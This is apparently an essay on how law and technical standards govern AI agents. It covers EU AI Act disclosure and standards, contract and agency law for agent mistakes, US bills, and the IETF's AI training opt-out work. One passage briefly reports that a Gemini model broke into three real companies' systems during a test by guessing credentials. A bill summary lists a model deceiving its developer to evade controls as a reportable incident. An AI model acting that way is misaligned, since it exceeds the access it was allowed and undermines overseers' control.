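One of the broadest rules that already apply to agent conduct is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which has applied since August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This duty does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances, or to some systems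 that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, Article 50(1) entitles the person who answers to know that the caller is an AI. If the agent fills in the booking form on the restaurant's website instead, it interacts only with software, and on a plain reading the article does not apply, even if a waiter reads the booking that evening. The article also does not require the agent to name its user or its maker, so a website operator who wants to know which company's agent is visiting still needs something like Web Bot Auth.

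The Act has stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor them after they go on sale. Kolt's doubts about supervision apply here too. He cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something close to a contradiction in asking people to check systems built to outperform them. The oversight duty may still be worth having because it gives somebody the power to stop the system, but people can't be relied on to catch every mistake.

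California has had a narrower rule since 2019. Its bot law, SB 1001, forbids using a bot online to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The person using the bot must intend to mislead, so a company that fails to mention that its agent is software does not necessarily break the law. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, would require disclosure from anyone who makes phone calls or sends text messages with AI that imitates a human. In February, Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills, listed it as introduced but not enacted.

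### California's rules for the largest developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to companies that develop very large models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties (TechBriefly, 2025).

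Part of SB 53 does concern what agents do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But the definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that tricked one pensioner out of their savings would fall far below that threshold, and other laws, such as those on fraud, would have to deal with it.

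### When an agent buys the wrong thing

American contract law has dealt with purchases by software for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they had agreed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA's official commentary treats the software as a tool and makes the person who uses it generally responsible for the result.

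If a user tells an agent to book a hotel in Paris and it reserves a non-refundable room in Paris, Texas, the booking will usually bind the user. Under UETA, a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated order form may cancel if the form gave no chance to correct the error, they notify the shop promptly, and they have not benefited from the goods. This rule covers errors that people make when dealing with someone else's software, but not errors by their own agent.

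In that case the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which offers limited protection. An American court will generally release a party who alone was mistaken only if the other side caused the mistake, or knew or should have known of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel in Paris, Texas, has no reason to suspect that a guest meant to book in France, but a shop that receives an order for a thousand kettles to be sent to a flat may have reason to suspect a mistake.

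Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a similar case in 2020. In 2017 a technical fault at Quoine, a local cryptocurrency exchange, had led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether the seller had known about the other side's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program itself knew nothing. This approach works when a programmer has chosen the price at which a program will trade. Nobody at an AI company chose the hotel in Texas, and the user wrote only one sentence, so a court would struggle to find a person whose knowledge mattered.

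Companies have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would extend easily to an agent that makes sales instead of giving advice.

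Agency law might offer the user a better argument than contract law. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions does not bind the principal unless the principal's own conduct made the agent seem authorized. Otherwise the other side can usually recover its loss from the human agent, who implicitly promised that they had authority. An AI agent cannot pay anyone, so the loss stays with the user or the hotel. The engineers' work could help a court decide which of them bears it. If the agent presented a token that limited spending to 300 euros, and the hotel accepted a booking for 500, the hotel could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the user had approved the higher amount.

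Agency law also normally allows a human agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. Kolt thinks lawmakers could adapt this rule for AI agents that create other agents, but doubts that it would settle what those agents owe to the human at the start of the chain.

Consumer law protects some buyers whether they or their agents made the choice. In the EU, for example, people can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. That right would cover kettles an agent ordered, but not a hotel room it booked for specific dates.

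### Harm to people who never used the agent

A contract binds only the parties who made it. If an agent damages a stranger's computer system or publishes a false accusation, the victim needs someone to sue. The candidates may include the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the customer who gave it the task, and each can blame the others or the agent.

Borrowing from agency law could make this worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that, because a principal's liability usually depends on how much control they exercise over the agent, operators of AI agents could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm would be judged by such things as access to safety tests and the ability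 to change the agent's design. This would put much of the burden on developers, who usually have more money and more ability to prevent harm than users do.

He does take one rule from the *Restatement*, which makes principals liable for harm caused by their negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI could apply to companies that design, deploy or oversee agents carelessly. But the *Restatement* limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and an agent that finds a method nobody expected may cause harm nobody foresaw.

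In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and manufacturers must pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects even if nobody was negligent. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are probably the most common kind when agents shop and book.

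Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main federal proposals on advanced AI on 4 December 2026, when none of them was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

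The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) published a summary of an earlier version. The incidents it listed for reporting to the new regulator included loss of control over a model and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

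Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Jacobs, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could also require limits on how fast the models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a formal Republican backer.

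Most of this concerns whether a model is safe to release, not how an agent should treat the websites and people it deals with. The main exception is the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim would not have to work out which of several companies was careless. The rule might not help the user whose agent booked a trip to the wrong Paris, because the user is not a third party.

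### Last year's technology and one country's territory

Opponents of detailed legislation argue that technology outpaces it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it relied on competing independent verifiers instead of fixed rules. Some evidence supports him. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU had to rework its AI Act during drafting to cover generative models. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

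The wording of existing statutes does not fit agents well. California's bot law defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are nearly all the work of software. That definition fits the fake social media accounts of 2018, but it may not cover an agent that logs in to its user's own account and shares it with the user. Article 50(1) of the AI Act is less dated, but it fits a chatbot talking to a customer better than an agent filling in forms.

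UETA has aged much better. Its drafters assumed that an electronic agent would only follow preset instructions, but they wrote in the commentary that software might one day be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Because the statute concerns the effect of an automated transaction and not how the software works, it applies about as well to an agent built on a language model as to an ordering system from 1999.

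The usual reply to the objection is that a statute can set the duty and leave the method open. The AI Act requires that people be informed they are talking to a machine, but does not prescribe the wording or an audible tone. The July FRONTIER Act put the main duties in the statute and gave the regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of detailed rules. Jacobs likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The reply is persuasive for duties such as disclosure and compensation, where the result matters more than the technique. It works less well when the duty itself depends on a technical fact, as in SB 53, whose threshold of computing operations could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

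The objection about territory is stronger. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards in place of different ones in fifty states. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought this provision bad enough to outweigh the rest of the draft, though in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed. The three current proposals leave states free to be stricter, so a developer could face several sets of rules within one country.

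Some differences between jurisdictions do more harm than others. A company can follow each country's disclosure rule in that country, or follow the strictest one everywhere. The AI Act already applies to companies based outside the EU if they sell their systems there. But if Brazil and California required agents to sign their requests in incompatible ways, a shop in one might be unable to recognise an agent from the other, and fines would not make the two methods compatible.

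Leaving the method open also shifts the difficulty to whoever has to comply. A small company that makes a booking agent can read Article 50 and still not know whether one sentence at the start of a call is enough if the receptionist misses it or passes the phone to a colleague. The company has to guess until a regulator's guidance, a court's judgment or a technical standard supplies the answer.

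## The case for laws that rely on technical standards

A legislature could spare the maker of the booking agent this guesswork by stating the duty in a statute and leaving a technical body to write down a method of meeting it. A company that used the method would count as having complied.

The European Union has regulated many products this way since 1985, when its governments gave up trying to write every technical detail into legislation. For example, EU law prohibits toys for children under three from having parts small enough to swallow or inhale. A European standard provides a test for this, using a cylinder about as wide as a small child's throat. Any part that fits inside the cylinder fails. Toymakers can therefore check their parts without guessing what a judge would call small, and legislators did not need to know how wide a child's throat is.

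*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the AI Act with earlier EU laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, because the Act borrows this product-safety model. The Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy and effective human oversight, and leaves technical standards to describe how a company can meet them.

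### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The process begins when the Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It replaced a 2023 request made before the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC may decline a request, and they, not the Commission, write the text.

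Experts from companies, universities and civil society draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which they join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings to catch problems early, though the Commission says they take no part in the drafting. The national bodies then comment on a draft and vote on the final text. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the comment stage in May. Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements the standard doesn't cover.

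A finished standard still has no special legal force. Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards organisations could, in principle, adopt one that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The Commission therefore checks the text against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and this citation creates the presumption of conformity.

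Manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are presumed to comply with the law unless an authority proves otherwise. The Commission slightly overstated this when it told the European Ombudsman that they are "automatically deemed compliant". Suppose an authority doubts that a company's software for sorting job applications complies with the Act. If the company followed a cited standard, the authority must show that the software breaks the Act, whereas a company that used its own method must persuade the authority that the method is good enough.

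The first AI standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it and still sell software that ranks applicants badly. Separate standards in the request cover accuracy and data quality, which affect applicants more directly. The high-risk duties will not apply to recruitment software until December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly to wait for the standards.

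A protocol from the IETF or the W3C cannot earn the presumption directly, because EU law reserves it for standards from three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. But those bodies can build outside specifications into their own standards. They did this with the W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which explain how to make pages usable by people with disabilities. The Commission cited the resulting standard, EN 301 549, so a public authority whose website follows it benefits from the presumption under the EU's web accessibility law. The same approach could work for Web Bot Auth if lawmakers required agents to identify their operators to websites and a European body adopted the IETF's protocol as one way to do it.

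### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU has so far relied on a code of practice instead of harmonised standards for the models inside most agents. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Until harmonised standards cover these duties, a provider may use the code to show that it meets them.

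The European Commission's AI Office launched the drafting in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from AI companies, universities, civil society, rights holders and governments. They sent in over 1,600 written submissions during three rounds of consultation, and four working groups discussed the drafts. Model providers also had workshops with the chairs, according to the Commission.

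The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the one on safety and security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. On 1 August the Commission confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission could not fine providers for breaching the duties until 2 August 2026.

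Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies initially signed the code. In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro.

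Signing the Code changes only how a company proves that it has met its duties, which are the same either way. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) has said it will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Under the Act, the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, and Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

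This is a weaker benefit than a cited standard confers. In the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers noted that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof does not shift to the Commission. The Code has not ended the guesswork either. Its eighth commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and in October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report reads the commitment as lawyers read statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, and adds a checklist for companies.

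### What the European texts ask of agents

ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported in May that the Commission considers agents fully covered by the AI Act, although the Act does not define them. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is classed as a systemic risk. Providers of such models must also consider their use in agents when managing risk. The help desk calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

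One passage in the Code comes close to the IETF's work. It lists ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols for agents, and tools for monitoring incidents as examples of safety measures. These measures are optional for signatories, and the Code does not specify a protocol. Its other provisions concern the dangers a model could pose to society at large, and little in them would help a hotel or a small website that has trouble with somebody's agent.

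Under a second code, providers should mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way and users of the systems should label deepfakes, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that the Commission has confirmed this code as adequate too. But the code does not cover the duty to tell a receptionist that the caller is an AI.

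The Commission published the final text of its guidelines on the Article 50 disclosure duty on 20 July 2026. The European Commission (2026) describes them as practical guidance for authorities and companies, and they do not bind the courts. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they include wording on who has to comply in the case of agents, and they leave only limited room for the exception for obvious AI. The maker of a booking agent would therefore be unwise to rely on a synthetic voice to make it obvious that the agent is an AI.

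Other governments have also addressed agents directly. Hogan Lovells' June round-up, *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), lists rules for "intelligent agents" from China's internet regulator and a playbook for agentic AI from Singapore.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question whether EU regulators' powers cover recent accidents during the testing of AI models. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. One possible gap is that the Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, although the Code asks signatories to assess risks during development too.

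### Voluntary standards in American law

American legislators also rely on standards, but less systematically. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own rules wherever this is practical. An agency can incorporate a standard into its rules by reference, which makes the standard legally binding. In 2024, for instance, the Justice Department required state and local governments to make their websites meet version 2.1 of the W3C's accessibility guidelines or be at least as accessible by other means. The W3C had already released version 2.2. In the EU, a public body can ignore the corresponding standard and prove in its own way that its website is accessible.

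The Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a binding rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most manufacturers are likely to follow it. A standard can also serve as a defence. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The law names one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards but does not regulate companies. On standards, California's SB 53 requires only that large developers explain how they incorporate national and international ones into their safety frameworks. It does not specify which standards, and following one does not count as compliance.

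NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents against attack. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Also in February, another part of NIST proposed a project to show how organisations could use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents and control their access. These documents contain no requirements for companies.

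NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, and the versions it proposed in 2025 include one for single agents and one for teams of agents. These could have more force, because federal agencies must apply controls from the catalogue to their own systems. An agency could then require the same of a company that sold it an agent, though other buyers could ignore the controls.

### Co-regulation and regulatory markets

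Scholars use the term "co-regulation" for arrangements like the EU's, in which a public authority sets the goals and keeps the power to punish, while private parties work out the details. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a version where each company writes its own rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. The idea is that companies know their products better than any regulator, and that the threat of punishment gives them a reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit.

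In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants from AI and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. For shopping agents, the government might set a maximum rate of purchases that users had not authorised. One private regulator might inspect the agents' permission systems, while a competitor made thousands of test purchases. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

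CEN and CENELEC agree on one method, whereas Hadfield and Clark want several methods to compete, which should show which ones work. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The government can prevent this only if it can measure the outcome itself, which is possible for unauthorised purchases but much harder for loyalty to the user. The independent verification organisations in Trahan's FRONTIER Act are closely related to this proposal.

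### When the standard settles a question of value

All these arrangements depend on what the statute leaves for others to settle. The width of a child's throat is a matter of fact, but someone has to choose how many good applicants a recruitment system may wrongly reject, and whether it may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, objected that the Commission's proposal left choices of this kind to CEN and CENELEC. They expected most of the real rule-making to happen in these private bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights. A company could interpret the Act for itself instead, but few would, because following the standards would be cheaper and safer.

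The Commission's request gives some support to this objection. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. In its request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to write specifications that ensure this level, and to make providers select and declare their own metrics and levels. So the question of how many errors are too many could pass from the legislature to the standards bodies and then to the company that sells the software, without anyone answering it.

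The Code has produced a similar case. Some companies' safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which deal with whether a company may go ahead because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. How much danger the public should accept because a rival has already imposed some is hardly a technical question, but the AI Office answered it at a meeting with the companies concerned.

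Defenders reply that the important choices stay in the law. *AI standardisation*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms and energy networks, argues that legislation sets the protection objectives and standards put them into practice in line with current technology. There are also safeguards. The request obliges CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights, and where a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the European consumer body ANEC took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can write its own specifications if the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights.

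The safeguards partly answer the objection by making it less likely that a standard will contradict the Act unnoticed, but they don't help much where the Act gives no answer. A better reply is that somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means. Without a standard, each company would decide for itself until a regulator or a court disagreed, and the public would have even less say. That is a good reason to prefer a standard to no standard, but a poor reason for legislators to leave open a question they could answer.

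Standards bodies could answer some of the questions about agents. If a statute required only that shopping agents act in their users' interests and left the rest to a standard, the committee writing the standard would have to decide whether an agent may favour a hotel that pays the agent's maker a commission, as long as the user is told. Some of the committee's members would probably work for companies that earn commissions. If the statute banned such payments, the committee would only have to work out how an auditor could detect one.

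## How several venues handled the AI training opt-out

An engineering body, a competition regulator and the drafters of a code of practice have already faced a dispute over whether websites can stay in search results while refusing AI uses of their pages. Website owners want to appear in search because it sends them readers. Many do not want AI companies to train models on their pages, or to use those pages to write answers that leave readers with no reason to visit.

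Training and grounding use web pages differently. In training, a company runs pages through a model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. After that, the model no longer needs the pages. In grounding, the company gives the model a page when it answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, work this way. So does an agent that reads three hotel reviews and tells its user which hotel to book. The dispute began with training, but grounding is the part that concerns what agents do.

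A site's traditional tool is robots.txt, a file whose format the IETF standardised in 2022 as RFC 9309. Each group of lines in the file names a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. If a company uses the same crawler for search and AI, the site has to accept both or refuse both. Even when the crawlers are separate, the site has to know all their names.

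In 2024 the Internet Architecture Board held a workshop on AI training opt-outs. According to its report, publishers had to find out from each AI company how to opt out, then keep watching for new companies and changed policies. The workshop also identified a deeper problem, which the report calls "crawl time vs. inference time". A site states its wishes when a crawler collects a page, but the company may use the page for several purposes afterwards, some of them much later.

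### The AI Preferences group and its deadline

The IETF approved the charter of its AI Preferences group on 7 January 2025. The group had until the end of August to finish two documents, a vocabulary of preferences and a method of attaching them to content (IETF's record of the group). The charter covers AI "development, deployment, and use", wording repeated in the group's July minutes (IETF, 2025), so preferences about AI answers were within the group's scope from the start.

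The first text came from Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy. According to *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), Open Future proposed a vocabulary in March 2025 and the group adopted it in May. A version from that summer, reproduced by Open Future (2025), had a broad outer category called "automated processing", which covered any automated analysis of text and data that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The wording nearly matches the definition of text and data mining in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The category included all the narrower ones, among them AI training, "AI use" and search.

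Much of the trouble was over "AI use", a proposed broad category for what happens after training. The August edition of Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes a debate over whether to include it, which ran through meetings in London and Madrid that July. Publishers had a good reason to want the category, because an AI answer can replace a visit to their site in a way that training alone does not.

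Search companies had good reason to worry about a broad opt-out. According to a summary of a later session, posted on the IETF's site, they told the group that they use AI models in search and also train models for it. The summary also notes that participants meant different things by "search". A search engine may need a language model to match a query with a page that shares none of its words. If "no AI" covered that use, a newspaper that opted out could disappear from ordinary results, where most publishers want to appear. A category wide enough to cover every AI answer might also cover a browser that translates a page for its reader.

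The chairs issued a working group last call, and it failed, according to their October 2025 slides on the IETF's site. On 23 September, the area director, Mike Bishop, had already moved both deadlines to August 2026. The last call's failure is roughly what the rule of rough consensus should produce, since nobody had answered the substantive objections and a majority would not have been enough to override them.

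The October edition of the same Open Future update describes how participants in Zurich that month tried categories based on outputs instead of inputs. Input categories let a site state which systems may take in its pages, while output categories let it state what those systems may produce from them, such as a link with a short excerpt or a generated summary. Output categories are attractive to site owners because they can see a summary but not what happened inside the company that made it.

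The matter was still unsettled in March 2026, when Mark Nottingham, one of the group's chairs, told the wider IETF that the "ai-output" idea had seemed promising in Zurich and that the group had since taken many of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary. The minutes, on the IETF's site, also record his complaint that the group made progress at its special meetings but very little between them.

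An automated summary of the same session, the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), describes the new aim as a "Minimum Viable Product". The IETF warns that these summaries may be inaccurate. The summary also notes a fear that a search engine could require a site to consent to AI training before indexing it. The vocabulary would then be of little use, because a site that depends on search could not safely state its real preference. No vocabulary can prevent this, so the remedy would have to come from the search companies or from somebody with power over them.

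Even the training category was hard to define. IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) records an argument in March about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. Chris Needham, a participant, wanted the definition to include every stage of producing a large general-purpose model. If fine-tuning did not count, a company could leave a newspaper's archive out of the original training, fine-tune the model on it later, and still claim to have respected the newspaper's wishes.

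At a meeting in April, Bradley Silver and Erin Simon asked how a private licence would override a publisher's public signal, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). A publisher might refuse training in general but sell a licence to one AI company.

### What remained in the vocabulary

Paul Keller of Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla published a new version of the vocabulary on 19 August 2026, twelve days before the new deadline. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has only two categories left.

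"AI Model Training" means using a page to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Fine-tuning changes parameters, so on a plain reading it counts. A model that only ranks search results does not generate content, so training it falls outside the category.

"Search" means using a page in an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send users to them. Each result must link to the page's original location, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the result is relevant. The definition excludes generated summaries. A site that allows search also allows the search company to train AI models on its pages, provided the company uses those models only for search.

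This answers the search companies' worry rather well. They can keep using AI to find and rank pages, but the permission does not extend to chatbots. A publisher who wants to appear in search results but not have their pages used for training would write "train-ai=n, search=y".

But neither category covers AI answers, which the group had argued about for more than a year. Suppose a search engine retrieves a newspaper's report and shows the user a three-paragraph summary. This is not "search", because that category excludes summaries, and it is not training, because no parameters change. Under Keller and Thomson's scheme, a recipient records each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown, and a use outside the vocabulary has no recorded preference. The draft doesn't specify a default for such uses, so each company may choose its own. The same applies to an agent that reads the report and summarises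 it for its user.

If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. A contract can override the signal, which addresses the licensing question from April. Keller and Thomson add that companies receiving a preference can choose whether to follow it, and that the document does not specify how they should decide.

The draft also carries a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the group. In early November, Alissa Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021 and now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, described the group's later work in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). According to Cooper, the group met in person at the end of August and revised both definitions. It had nearly settled on a meaning for training and had provisionally agreed on most of the wording for search, but it was still arguing about AI use. The second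 deadline had therefore passed with neither document finished.

### One token for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a new signal that lets a site refuse AI training at all participating companies. That afternoon Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, told the AI Preferences mailing list that he had submitted an Internet-Draft specifying the signal and that Anthropic had started to build support for it (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

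Kelley proposes reusing the line in robots.txt that normally names a crawler. The site instead writes a "policy token" there, which stands for a purpose. A newspaper's file might read as follows, with the second group taken from the example in Kelley's draft.

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first group applies to every crawler that the file does not name, and disallows the drafts folder. A search crawler reads this group and collects everything outside that folder. The second group matches no real crawler, so it does not affect what anyone fetches. A company that supports the token looks it up separately before using a page for training.

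The company then applies the ordinary robots.txt rule, under which the longest matching path takes precedence. A news story matches only "/", which covers the whole site, so the newspaper has refused training on it. A photograph in the press kit matches both "/" and the longer "/press-kit/", so the newspaper has allowed training on the photograph.

The star in the first group never matches the token, so a site owner who has blocked all crawlers with a star has not expressed a preference about training. The same is true of any owner whose robots.txt file was written before the token existed. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a training crawler can respect the token and still request every page, since the token concerns only what happens to the page afterwards.

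The AI Preferences group already had its own mechanism. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) lets a site add a new line, "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", to robots.txt or send the same text in a header with each page. The header is useful for sites that want different rules for individual files. However, software written for the old format may not understand the new line, and Sasson notes that Google's robots.txt parser discards lines it does not recognise.

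Kelley's token introduces no new kind of line, which Cooper considers its main advantage because many crawlers already in use could read it. The companies still have to make their systems look for the token and pass the result to whoever assembles the training data, and none had done so when they made their announcements. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and Anthropic has given no date.

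### The same lines with different effects

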